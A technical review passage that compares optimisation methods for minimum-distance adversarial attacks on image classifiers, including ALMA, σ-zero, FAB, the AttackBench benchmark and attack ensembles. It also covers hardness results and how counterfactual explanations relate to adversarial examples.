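The attack was slightly worse than DDN or an attack by Brendel and colleagues on a few robustly trained networks. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hinder the attack's first steps. Rescaling lengthens a tiny gradient but can't correct its direction.

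### A moving threshold for L0

For the L0 distance, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, keep a weighted sum but fix its weight. They replace the count of changed values with a smooth approximation and minimise

$$f(x + \delta) + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

where $d$ is the number of input values. With their setting of $\sigma = 0.001$, a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99, one of 0.1 as 0.91 and one of 0.01 as 0.09. In the form $D + c \cdot f$, the weight $c$ equals $d$, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

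One weight can work for every image because of how the loss is defined. The loss is the hinge on the logit margin plus 1 while the attack is failing, and zero once it succeeds. The distance term is always below 1, so any success has a lower total than any failure. The penalty is therefore exact for the smoothed distance, whatever the network or the image. However, the extra 1 doesn't help gradient descent, because its gradient is zero on both sides of the boundary.

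The program also rescales the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, so the distance term can move the input at full speed after a success even though its weight is small. It then sets every change below a threshold $\tau$ to zero. With $\tau = 0.3$, changes of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.02 become 0.5, 0 and 0. If the result still succeeds, $\tau$ rises by up to 0.01, and otherwise it falls by the same amount. Adjusting the threshold thus replaces the search for $c$. Cinà and colleagues used the same starting threshold, step size and $\sigma$ on all their models and datasets.

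### Estimating the multiplier

An augmented Lagrangian keeps the weight and corrects it using the size of the violation. Let $y$ be the value of the constraint, which holds when $y \le 0$. For an attack, $y$ can be the logit margin. The method adds to the distance a penalty with two parameters, a multiplier $\mu$ and a penalty parameter $\rho$. A common choice is

$$P(y) = \frac{\max(0,\, \mu + \rho y)^2 - \mu^2}{2\rho}$$

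whose derivative is $\max(0,\, \mu + \rho y)$. At the boundary, where $y = 0$, the derivative equals $\mu$, so $\mu$ acts there as the penalty weight. After minimising $D + P$, the program replaces $\mu$ with the derivative at the point it has found:

$$\mu \;\leftarrow\; \max(0,\, \mu + \rho y)$$

A failure makes $y$ positive and raises the multiplier. A success with room to spare lowers it.

Take the earlier example with $D = \delta^2$ and $y = 2 - \delta$, for which the correct multiplier is 4. Setting the derivative of $D + P$ to zero gives $\delta = (\mu + 2\rho)/(2 + \rho)$. With $\rho = 8$ and a first multiplier of 0, three updates give:

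| Run | $\mu$ before | $\delta$ | Violation | $\mu$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.600 | 0.400 | 3.200 |
| 2 | 3.200 | 1.920 | 0.080 | 3.840 |
| 3 | 3.840 | 1.984 | 0.016 | 3.968 |

The first run uses an ordinary quadratic penalty and stops at 1.6, as the squared hinge did at $c = 4$. Each update then removes four fifths of the remaining error. A quadratic penalty alone would need a weight above 100 to make the error as small as in the third run.

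If $\mu$ is exactly 4, the minimum is at exactly 2 for any positive $\rho$. This smooth penalty can therefore solve the constrained problem with finite values of $\mu$ and $\rho$. The rule that a penalty can't be both smooth and exact applies only to penalties that are never negative, and this one is negative when the constraint is satisfied with slack.

The squared term also helps with non-convex margins. In the cliff example, no fixed weight on the signed margin gives the solution at 2.1. With $\rho = 3$ and a first multiplier of 0, four runs of an augmented Lagrangian stop at 1.09, 1.88, 2.34 and 2.10. The multiplier grows until the search goes over the cliff, then drops almost to its correct value of 0.42. Each run has to start from the previous result, because a fourth run from the original input would stop on the gentle slope again.

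### The ALMA attack

Rony and colleagues found that the standard procedure is too slow for attacks, because it minimises the sum almost completely before each update of $\mu$. It also needs a rule for ending each minimisation, so the total number of iterations isn't known in advance. Their attack, ALMA, changes the input and the multiplier together in every iteration. The constraint is a version of the difference-of-logits ratio, and the distance can be any differentiable measure. They tested ALMA with the L1 and L2 norms, CIEDE2000, LPIPS and SSIM, a measure of structural similarity.

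Updating $\mu$ so often makes it spike, and each spike pushes the input too far past the boundary. ALMA therefore mixes the new value $\hat\mu$ with the old one:

$$\mu \;\leftarrow\; \alpha\mu + (1 - \alpha)\hat\mu$$

In a test on a single MNIST image, smoothing with $\alpha = 0.9$ reduced the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. Rony and colleagues recommend increasing $\alpha$ from 0.5 for 100 iterations to 0.9 for 1,000 or more, because heavy smoothing slows progress in short runs.

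They also chose a penalty with a steeper derivative than the common one. With $\mu = \rho = 1$ and a violation of 0.5, the common penalty gives $\hat\mu = 1.5$ and theirs gives 2.125. After smoothing with $\alpha = 0.9$, their $\mu$ becomes about 1.11. With the common penalty, $\mu$ rose too slowly, so the program raised $\rho$ instead.

Raising $\rho$ makes success more likely but usually increases the final distance, so ALMA raises it sparingly. Until it finds an adversarial example, ALMA checks the constraint value every ten iterations and multiplies $\rho$ by 1.2 if the value hasn't fallen by at least 5% since the previous check. After the first success, $\rho$ stays constant.

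ALMA chooses its initial step size so that the first step increases the distance by a set amount, for example 0.1 for the L2 norm. The user has to choose this amount for each distance measure, and Rony and colleagues suggest about a tenth of the distance one expects to find. ALMA keeps the initial step size until the first success and then reduces it to a hundredth of its starting value. Short runs can give poor results. On the robustly trained CROWN-IBP network, the median L2 distance was 4.96 after 100 iterations and 1.26 after 1,000.

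### A multiplier for every rule

The same method can handle rules that connect several features, such as a limit on the ratio of debt to income. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, look for the smallest L2 change that causes misclassification and also satisfies a list of differentiable rules $g_j(x') \le b_j$. The misclassification condition and every rule each have their own multiplier and penalty parameter. For rule $j$, the update is

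$$\lambda_j \;\leftarrow\; \max\big(0,\, \lambda_j + \rho_j\,(g_j(x') - b_j)\big)$$

Suppose two rules both have $\lambda_j = \rho_j = 1$. If the input exceeds the first limit by 0.5, that rule's multiplier rises to 1.5. If the input is 2 below the second limit, that rule's multiplier falls to 0 and the rule no longer affects the search. At regular intervals, the program also multiplies $\rho_j$ by a constant for each rule that the input still breaks, until $\rho_j$ reaches a ceiling such as 10,000.

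Unlike a fixed weight, a multiplier adapts to each rule and each applicant.

Nishad and colleagues tested the multiplier method on loan applications, among other data, and counted an attack as successful only if the result obeyed every rule. With an L2 limit of 0.4 and 300 iterations, the method succeeded on 45.2% of loan applications. MoEvA2, an evolutionary search that also takes the rules into account, succeeded on 19.4%, and projected gradient descent, which ignores them, succeeded on none. When both methods that use the rules ran for 625 iterations and MoEvA2's population was ten times as large, MoEvA2 succeeded on 69.4% and the multiplier method on 56.6%, though MoEvA2 took about six times as long per iteration. So for at least one application in eight, a permitted change existed that the multiplier method did not find.

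The paper describes an attack, but finding a counterfactual explanation for a loan applicant, subject to rules that keep the result plausible, is the same optimisation problem. None of the counterfactual libraries compared earlier estimates multipliers in this way. GradCFA's threshold rule comes closest, but its increase in weight doesn't accumulate, so a term that keeps missing its threshold gets no further weight.

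Some domain rules are not written down. For two datasets from water plants, Nishad and colleagues derived such a rule from the data by looking for a weighted sum of the sensor readings that stays close to zero in normal operation. The attack has to keep that sum below its normal average plus one standard deviation. As printed, the rule has no lower limit, so a strongly negative sum would pass.

### Adjusting the weight by success alone

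Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, treat the search as a game between two players. One player changes the input to minimise a weighted sum of distance and classification loss, and the other adjusts the weight after each step. The second player uses the real label, so it raises the weight after a failure and lowers it after a success. These changes are multiplicative, which keeps the weight positive, and the program smooths them over time, as ALMA does.

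The main difference from an augmented Lagrangian is that the weight changes in the same way after a narrow failure as after a wide one. The two players also optimise different functions, because the first needs a smooth loss and the second uses the label. The theory therefore guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium than it would for a zero-sum game.

For norms without a useful gradient, Matyasko and Chau replace the gradient of the distance with a proximal step. This step finds the best trade-off between a small norm and closeness to the result of the last gradient step. For L1, it is the shrinkage step of the elastic-net attack. For L0, it sets every change below a threshold to zero and leaves the others as they are. Matyasko and Chau used a learning rate of 0.1 for the weight throughout, but chose the learning rate for the input from three values for each model.

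### General constrained solvers

One can also give the constrained problem to a general solver such as PyGRANSO, which allows kinks in the objective and constraints as long as they are differentiable almost everywhere. It estimates curvature from earlier gradients, uses a local model to choose a direction that lowers the objective and the constraint violations together, and sets the step length by a line search.

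Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, found that they had to reformulate the problem for the solver to handle images. An L-infinity limit has a gradient with very few non-zero entries, so they replaced it with a separate limit on each pixel. This creates a very large number of constraints, which they combined into one by taking the L2 norm of the violations. For example, violations of 0.03 and 0.04 become a single violation of 0.05. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image, the solver finished within ten minutes only when they made both changes. They also had to cap the classification loss, because the solver otherwise kept increasing it and made little progress on the constraints.

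The solver's strength is its generality. With LPIPS as the distance and a capped margin loss, it found a successful attack within the distance limit for every image tested, while an earlier penalty method succeeded on 97.0% and a projection method on 38.5%. These were fixed-budget attacks, and Liang and colleagues left the minimum-distance problem for later work. *NCVX* (2022) lists that problem among the solver's applications, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) applies constraint folding to it as well.

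### Following or approximating the boundary

DeepFool avoids a weight by treating the classifier as linear near the current input. It moves to the nearest boundary of that linear model and repeats until the label changes. This takes few steps, but the attack stops at its first success and does not then reduce the distance. In the cliff example, the margin at the start is 2 and its slope is one half, so the first step goes to $\delta = 4$. DeepFool would succeed and stop there, at almost twice the minimum of 2.1. FMN would also begin with a radius of 4, but would then shrink it.

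Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) also uses a linear model, but keeps refining the result after it succeeds. It accounts for the valid range when computing the nearest boundary point, and it pulls the search back towards the original input. Its untargeted form needs the gradients of all the classes, so 100 iterations on a ten-class dataset take 1,000 backward passes. Rony and colleagues had to use a targeted form on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

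The attack by Brendel and colleagues starts from a point across the decision boundary, such as an image of another class. A short binary search finds a point near the boundary between that image and the original. The attack then moves along the boundary towards the original, solving a small optimisation problem at each step for the best move within a limited region. It needs a successful starting point, and its result can depend on which one the user provides. In principle it could minimise other distances, but its implementation has a specialised solver for each norm.

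### A search over budgets

Repeating a fixed-budget attack at different budgets replaces the search for $c$ with a search for $\varepsilon$, so it keeps the outer loop. Rony and colleagues ran such a search with Croce and Hein's targeted version of projected gradient descent, to a precision of 0.01 in L2 distance. The search used about 24,500 queries per MNIST image, compared with 2,000 for ALMA with 1,000 iterations.

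If the attack fails at a budget large enough to succeed, bisection rules out all smaller budgets and returns a change that is too large. This probably happened on one robustly trained MNIST network, where the median distance was 3.36, compared with 1.55 for ALMA.

### The settings that remain

Each method still leaves some choices to the user:

| Method | What it adjusts | Distances | Main settings left | Main weakness |
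|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | radius | L2 | first radius, $\gamma$, step size | limited to L2 |
| FMN | radius | L0, L1, L2, L-infinity | $\gamma$, step size | noisy or flat gradients at the start |
| σ-zero | sparsity threshold | L0 | first threshold, step size, $\sigma$ | limited to L0 |
| ALMA | multiplier, then $\rho$ | any differentiable | size of first step, smoothing | short runs |
| Matyasko and Chau | weight | those with a simple proximal step | learning rates | ignores the size of a failure |
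| PyGRANSO | direction and step length | almost any differentiable | cap on the loss, folding | many constraints |
| FAB | linear model of the boundary | L1, L2, L-infinity | step limits, restarts | many classes |
| Brendel and colleagues | position along the boundary | L0, L1, L2, L-infinity | starting point, region size | needs a success to start from |
| Budget search | budget | those with a projection | settings of the inner attack | number of queries |

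These settings can matter as much as the weight did. Pintor and colleagues chose the best settings for each attack both separately for every image and once for the whole dataset. On a robustly trained MNIST network, FMN's median L0 distance was 9 pixels with per-image settings and 33 with shared ones. For the attack by Brendel and colleagues, the figures were 8 and 152.

Separate tuning meant running each attack 10 to 16 times per image, which brings back an outer loop, though over settings other than $c$. *HO-FMN* (2024) automates the choice of settings for FMN. It also starts the radius at infinity, so the first steps can explore without a distance limit.

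## How close do these methods come to the smallest possible change?

A successful search gives only an upper bound on the minimum distance and does not show how far that bound is above the minimum. For a very small network, a verification program can compute the minimum, which gives the exact gap. For larger networks, researchers run several attacks on the same images and compare the distances, or compare each attack with the best result from a large collection. These comparisons can show that an attack performs poorly, but even the smallest distance found may be far above the minimum.

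### Comparing the attack with a proven minimum

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) tested Carlini and Wagner's attack against proven minimum distances. The study used Reluplex, a program that takes a ReLU network, an image and a distance, and either finds an input of the required class within that distance or proves that none exists. A ReLU network is linear for any fixed set of units that output zero, but the number of possible sets can double with every unit, so the network had to be tiny. It had 24 units in each hidden layer and about 20,000 weights, and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly.

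For each image and target class, they ran the attack, then bisected the interval between zero and the attack's distance until it was shorter than 0.001. If the attack finds an L-infinity change of 0.042, this takes six rounds. Ten images with nine targets each gave 90 cases. They did this for the L-infinity and L1 distances, and for a second network trained on adversarial examples. Many cases ran out of time, and the table covers only those that finished.

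| Network and distance | Finished cases | Attack's mean distance | Mean proven minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the individual cases' percentages, so it differs from the ratio of the two means. The average gap was between 6% and 12%, excluding the row with only six cases. The figure for the ordinary network may not hold for the cases that ran out of time, because those needed larger changes. The attack's mean L-infinity distance was 0.042 in the 38 finished cases and about 0.078 in the other 52.

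Individual results could be much worse. In many cases the minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance, and for an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the proven L-infinity examples were 21% to 47% closer to the original than the attack's. Carlini and colleagues attribute these gaps to local minima. Gradient descent found the proven minimum when they moved the starting point slightly towards it, but moving the starting point randomly helped little.

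The hinge is an exact penalty for a ReLU network, so the L1 gap must come from the descent or from the weights tried. Part of the L-infinity gap may arise because Carlini and Wagner's published L-infinity attack lowers its threshold in coarse steps, by a tenth each time.

The attack's errors largely cancelled when Carlini and colleagues compared networks trained with and without adversarial training. In the 35 cases that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the mean minimum L-infinity distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The mean distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. In seven of these cases, adversarial training reduced the minimum, by 12.8% on average.

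### What the hardness results rule out

A fast algorithm that always finds the smallest possible change is unlikely to exist. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP).

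Artelt and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a value of Wachter and colleagues' weighted sum within some factor of the best possible, even if the permitted factor grows exponentially with the size of the model. Their theorems cover ReLU networks with one hidden layer, forests of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes-or-no inputs.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle lists conditions such as "$x_1$ is false, or $x_2$ is true, or $x_3$ is false", and the task is to find values that satisfy all of them. The network outputs 0 if its inputs satisfy every condition and at least $M$ otherwise, and the target score is 0.

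Suppose there are ten inputs, each changed input adds 1 to the weighted sum, and an algorithm guarantees a sum within a factor of 1,000 of the minimum. Let $M = 101$. If the puzzle has a solution, the minimum is at most 10, so the algorithm must return a sum of at most 10,000. Any answer that breaks a condition has a squared error of at least $101^2 = 10{,}201$, so the algorithm's answer must satisfy every condition and so solve the puzzle.

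The hard part of this construction is reaching the target score at all. Attacks on image classifiers rarely face that difficulty, since most can change the class of nearly every image if the distance is unlimited. A 2018 theorem by Weng and colleagues, which Artelt and colleagues cite, is about the distance itself. For a ReLU network with $n$ neurons, no fast algorithm can always come within a factor of roughly $\ln n$ of the smallest L1 change. For 1,000 neurons, that factor is about 7.

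These statements concern the worst case, so they are compatible with an average gap of 12% on ordinary digits. For continuous features and non-convex models, Artelt and colleagues describe the optimality of gradient-based explanations as an open problem.

### Comparing the penalty attack with newer ones

Verification was infeasible for larger networks, so Rony and colleagues compared ALMA, their augmented Lagrangian attack, with other attacks on the same images. For each dataset, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 1,000 images and three networks, one trained ordinarily and two adversarially. The next table gives the geometric mean of the three networks' median distances. The penalty attack was the elastic-net attack for L1 and Carlini and Wagner's attack, with the relevant distance substituted, for the other distances. It used nine weights with up to 1,000 iterations each, while ALMA ran for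 1,000 iterations.

| Distance and dataset | Penalty attack | Its forward passes | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 7,976 | 0.38 |
| L2, ImageNet | 0.57 | 7,248 | 0.35 |
| L1, CIFAR-10 | 5.44 | 4,284 | 3.69 |
| L1, ImageNet | 12.83 | 3,758 | 12.10 |
| CIEDE2000, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 6,729 | 0.78 |
| CIEDE2000, ImageNet | 1.39 | 5,635 | 0.63 |
| LPIPS, CIFAR-10 | 0.0047 | 6,658 | 0.0060 |
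| LPIPS, ImageNet | 0.0207 | 4,950 | 0.0113 |

On CIFAR-10 the L2 results are close, and ALMA's main advantage is needing only an eighth as many passes. On ImageNet the penalty attack's changes are 63% longer than ALMA's. Allowing the penalty attack 10,000 iterations at each weight changed neither median, so short runs don't explain the gap.

The step size may explain why the penalty attack finds larger changes than ALMA. On the ordinary ImageNet network, the penalty attack's median L2 distance was 0.21 and ALMA's was 0.10. Under the tanh change of variables, an Adam step of 0.01, the usual setting, can change a pixel value by up to 0.005. A standard ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and changing all of them by 0.005 gives an L2 distance of 1.9. The first step can therefore be almost twenty times as long as ALMA's median distance. The optimiser then has to reduce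 the distance, and it may not reach the nearest adversarial example.

The combined LPIPS figures don't show how much the results differed by type of network. On the ordinary networks, ALMA was far better, with 0.0012 against the penalty attack's 0.0032 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0024 against 0.0239 on ImageNet. On all four adversarially trained networks, the penalty attack was better, and on one of them its median was about a third of ALMA's (0.0064 against 0.0182). Searching over the weight can therefore still find smaller changes, but it takes several times the computation.

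ALMA did not always find smaller changes than the other newer attacks either. For L1 on ImageNet, the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) had a median change of 7.58 against ALMA's 12.10, although FMN failed on 6% of the images and ALMA on none. For L2, a search over budgets with a fixed-budget attack gave 0.34, slightly smaller than ALMA's 0.35, but it used six times as many passes.

DDN, which adjusts a radius instead of a weight, also does well with few iterations. With 100 iterations, its median was 0.43 on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than the penalty attack's, and 0.51 on ImageNet, which was better. ALMA and FMN had medians at least as good as DDN's with the same number of iterations. In the earlier timing test, Carlini and Wagner's full attack took more than 35 hours for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. At the same speed, 100 iterations would take about ten minutes.

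### The network that the penalty attack could not break

Rony and colleagues do not explain why Carlini and Wagner's attack almost always failed on CROWN-IBP, the robustly trained MNIST network, but their other results narrow down the possible reasons.

Increasing the iterations at each weight from 1,000 to 10,000 did not change the attack's success rate of 2.6%. The elastic-net attack, which has the same hinge and the same kind of search over the weight, had a success rate of 91%, so a weighted sum can change the class on this network. However, its changes were much larger than ALMA's, with a median L1 distance of 86 against 5.65.

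The two penalty attacks differ in how they keep pixels in the valid range. The elastic-net attack clips them, while Carlini and Wagner's attack uses tanh. Tanh shrinks the gradient of a black pixel to almost zero, and most of an MNIST image is black. If the network's own gradients are also small, Adam may have almost no gradient to follow. This can't be the whole explanation, because the tanh attack succeeded on more than 99% of images for the other three MNIST networks.

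### Comparing with the best of many attacks

When researchers compare their own attack with others, readers may doubt how well they tuned the others. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of about 20 untargeted attacks under the same conditions, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. They report more than 800 configurations, but their breakdown adds up to 650.

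The benchmark allows each attack 2,000 queries per image. After that, it returns only zero gradients and the correct label. It saves the closest successful input from the run, even if the attack's own code returns a worse one. For fixed-budget attacks, it searches over ten budgets within the same query limit.

Cinà and colleagues shortened the runs of Carlini and Wagner's attack to fit the limit of 2,000 queries. The attack's original settings allow 180,000.

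The benchmark scores an attack by comparing its distances with the smallest distance that any of the attacks found for the same image. Let $d_i$ be the attack's distance for image $i$, $d_i^*$ the best known one, and $\varepsilon_0$ the largest of the best known distances. For the images that the network initially classifies correctly, the score, called optimality, is equivalent to

$$\frac{\sum_i \max(0,\, \varepsilon_0 - d_i)}{\sum_i (\varepsilon_0 - d_i^*)}$$

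Take three images with best known distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and an attack that finds 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0:

| Image | Best known | Attack | $0.9$ minus best | $0.9$ minus attack, at least 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The score is $1.0/1.1$, or 91%. Graphically, this compares the areas above the two curves of robustness against budget.

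An attack can score highly even when some of its changes are considerably larger than necessary. If a fourth image needs a change of 10 and the attack finds it, $\varepsilon_0$ rises from 0.9 to 10. The attack's score then rises to 99.3%, although its changes to the second and third images are still 20% and 11% too large. The best known distances are only upper bounds on the minimum, so even a score of 100% would not prove that an attack finds the smallest possible changes.

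For L2 on CIFAR-10, DDN tied for first with APGD, Croce and Hein's version of projected gradient descent, both averaging 92.9%. No version of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack was among the top five on either dataset. The elastic-net attack was fifth for L1 on both. The table gives the L2 scores on the five CIFAR-10 networks, with averages calculated from them.

| Attack and library | Ordinary | Certified defence | Training against unseen attacks | Gradient-hiding defence | Training with extra data | Average |
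|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| ALMA, AdvLib | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |
| C&W, AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| C&W, Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| C&W, CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| C&W, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
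| C&W, Torchattacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |

On the ordinary network, the three best versions of the penalty attack are within four points of DDN and ALMA, even with so few queries. The differences are much larger on unusual defences, where ALMA loses the lead it had in its designers' comparison. Its average is below that of three versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack, mainly because of low scores on two networks.

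The certified defence is a CIFAR-10 network trained with CROWN-IBP. It misclassifies about 61% of the images before any attack, and the benchmark counts those as successes at distance zero. Foolbox's version of Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the class of about 99% of the remaining images, compared with about 69% for AdvLib's version and about 27% for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's. The failure on the MNIST network may therefore depend as much on settings as on the penalty method.

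Designers of DDN, FMN and σ-zero, all of which rank highly, helped write *AttackBench*. But one of its writers also designed ALMA, which did not do well in this table.

The running times hardly differ when the attacks use the same number of queries. In the benchmark, DDN took 262 seconds to run about 1,000 iterations on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, as did AdvLib's version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. DDN is faster in practice because it needs fewer iterations.

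Nearly all the top attacks rescale or project the gradient, so its raw size doesn't determine the length of a step. They also tend to reduce the step size during the run, and none of the attacks that ranked first keeps it fixed.

### One attack, several programs

Scores for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack vary by 17 points between versions, and some other attacks vary much more. For the L1 version of APGD on CIFAR-10, the original code scored 90.9% and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's code scored 26%. The toolbox starts the attack from five random points instead of one at every budget, so it reaches the query limit before trying small budgets.

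The choice of loss produced another large gap. On ImageNet with the L2 norm, AdvLib's version of APGD scored 95.9% and the original scored 36.2%. AdvLib uses the difference-of-logits-ratio loss by default, while the original code ran with cross-entropy.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's version of Carlini and Wagner's attack computes the gradients of two logits separately instead of computing the gradient of their difference in one pass, so it reaches the query limit sooner. But on the network trained against unseen attacks, the toolbox's L-infinity version of the attack scored 61.7%, while AdvLib's scored 0.6%, so neither library is always the better choice.

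Coding errors can also distort a comparison. Rony and colleagues found that PerC-AL, a colour-based attack, computed the CIEDE2000 formula incorrectly, which gave it wrong distances and gradients. PerC-AL's median colour difference on CIFAR-10 was 2.72, compared with 0.78 for ALMA.

Some of the low-ranking scores in *AttackBench* look doubtful too. Torchattacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass on the ordinary network, and its 5.2% success rate is probably the network's own error rate. The table gives it a score of 66.2%, but an attack that changes nothing should score 0%.

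### Ensembles of attacks

Each attack in the benchmark found the closest adversarial example for some images and missed it for others, so none had a perfect score. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest change found for each image gives a tighter upper bound on the smallest possible change. AutoAttack, the standard ensemble, runs four attacks at one fixed perturbation budget: two versions of APGD, the fast adaptive boundary attack, and Square, which doesn't use gradients.

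Scionis and colleagues build ensembles from a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks: ALMA, DDN, FMN, σ-zero, a minimum-norm version of APGD, and Matyasko and Chau's PDGD and PDPGD. The pool excludes Carlini and Wagner's attack and the elastic-net attack, so no member repeats its search at a series of weights. ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD and σ-zero still minimise a weighted sum.

A greedy procedure divides a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image among the attacks. It starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds whatever raises the average score most per extra query. It can lengthen an existing run, start a new one from a random point, or aim one at a particular wrong class. Scionis and colleagues chose the allocations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others.

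For L2, the largest ensemble uses 6,100 of its 12,000 queries on PDGD, 3,000 on ALMA and the rest on APGD. It leaves out DDN, the best single L2 attack in the earlier benchmark, presumably because DDN adds little to what the others find. The L0 ensemble relies mostly on σ-zero, and the L1 and L-infinity ensembles rely mostly on APGD.

The largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve of robustness against budget on all 13 test networks for L1, 12 for L2 and 10 for L-infinity. This comparison puts AutoAttack at a slight disadvantage. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines, which overstate robustness wherever the true curve falls below them.

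At the single budget that robustness rankings normally use, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks for L2 and on 10 for L1. For L-infinity, the most common setting, AutoAttack was stronger on 8 of the 13, but its average lead across all 13 was only 0.2 percentage points. AutoAttack used about 200 to 7,000 queries per image for one budget, depending on the network and the distance, while the ensemble used 12,000 to cover every budget.

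### How a weak search makes a model look safer

A weak attack misses some of the adversarial examples within a budget, so the model looks more robust than it is. On one ImageNet defence with an L2 budget of 3.0, 20.3% of the images withstood AutoAttack, but 15.5% withstood the largest ensemble of Scionis and colleagues. They tested 1,000 images, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at least 48 of them.

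Removing the limit on distance is a simple way to detect a failing attack. The attack can then turn the image into a picture of something else, so it should always succeed. A tester who used only Carlini and Wagner's attack on the CROWN-IBP digit network would have thought 97% of the images were safe from changes of any size, but ALMA changed the class of half of them within an L2 distance of 1.26.

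More computation can only lower a measured curve, and Scionis and colleagues use this to save queries. If a new defence already does worse after 4,000 queries than an established one does after 12,000, they reject it without running the remaining queries. This comparison is sound under the same ensemble, but it doesn't prove that the established defence is truly more robust, because a stronger attack might lower that defence's curve too.

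A weak search produces a counterfactual explanation that overstates how much a person needs to change. If a refused loan applicant needs £15,000 more income to be approved, a search that overshoots the smallest change by 12% gives an increase of £16,800.

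## Why is one result called an explanation and the other an attack?

Wachter and colleagues called a minimal adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name", but they had two reservations. They objected to attacks that change many variables slightly, and they suspected that altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, whereas a counterfactual should describe a "possible world". That phrase comes from philosophy, where David Lewis held that "if S had happened, Q would have happened" is true when Q happens in the closest possible world where S does. Wachter and colleagues thought it at least as important for a counterfactual to be possible as to be close. They did not expect counterfactuals to explain image classifiers reliably until researchers could characterise natural images better.

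### Do the changed features mean anything?

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that the two searches solve the same problem but argue that neither reservation accounts for the difference. Against the first, they cite an attack that makes a network misclassify most images by changing a single pixel. That change is sparse and visible, but nobody would call it an explanation. Against the second, they note that adversarial images can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera, so such images exist in the real world even if they are contrived.

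One view is that the difference lies in whether the changed features mean something to people. Income and exam grades do, but the redness of one pixel does not, so it can't explain why a classifier labelled a photograph "building". The features a person would consider relevant, such as windows, are spread over many pixels.

An image classifier could still have counterfactual explanations if a program searched over internal features with a known meaning. Browne and Swift imagine a hidden neuron that responds to hubcaps. Its activation is 0.32, and the explanation is that the network would have output "car" instead of "building" if the activation had been 0.87. They concede that neurons with such a clear meaning seem to be the exception. Researchers examined one neuron that responds to cats and foxes but also to cars.

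### Is the new label wrong?

Freiesleben (2022), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines a classifier that is always right. Given a picture of a 3, a search can find the closest picture that this classifier labels 9, but that picture really shows a 9. The classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same thing.

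Freiesleben's definitions differ in two ways. With $C(x')$ for the predicted class and $y(x')$ for the correct one, they are:

- A counterfactual minimises $D(x, x')$ subject to $C(x') \neq C(x)$.
- An adversarial example satisfies $D(x, x') < \varepsilon$, $C(x') \neq C(x)$ and $C(x') \neq y(x')$.

An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. An adversarial example also only has to be close enough to the original input for the attacker's purpose, whereas a counterfactual must be as close as possible.

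Closeness to the original input matters for an explanation because people read every change as a reason. Suppose that £15,000 more income is enough for a loan, but the search returns an example that also has an unnecessary change of gender. The applicant would conclude that gender affected the decision, even if the model doesn't use it. An attacker doesn't need the changes to be informative and may prefer a more distant example, since distant examples transfer better to other models.

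Taken strictly, this condition excludes many of the results penalty methods return, because these methods often fail to find the smallest change. Freiesleben treats closeness as the less important of the two differences and allows that a change slightly larger than the smallest one can still be a useful explanation.

### Testing the two accounts

Browne and Swift would readily call the applicant's rise in income from £30,000 to £45,000 an explanation, because income is a meaningful feature. Freiesleben would call it a counterfactual because no smaller rise would lead to approval. It would also be an adversarial example if approving someone who earns £45,000 is a mistake, for instance because such people usually default.

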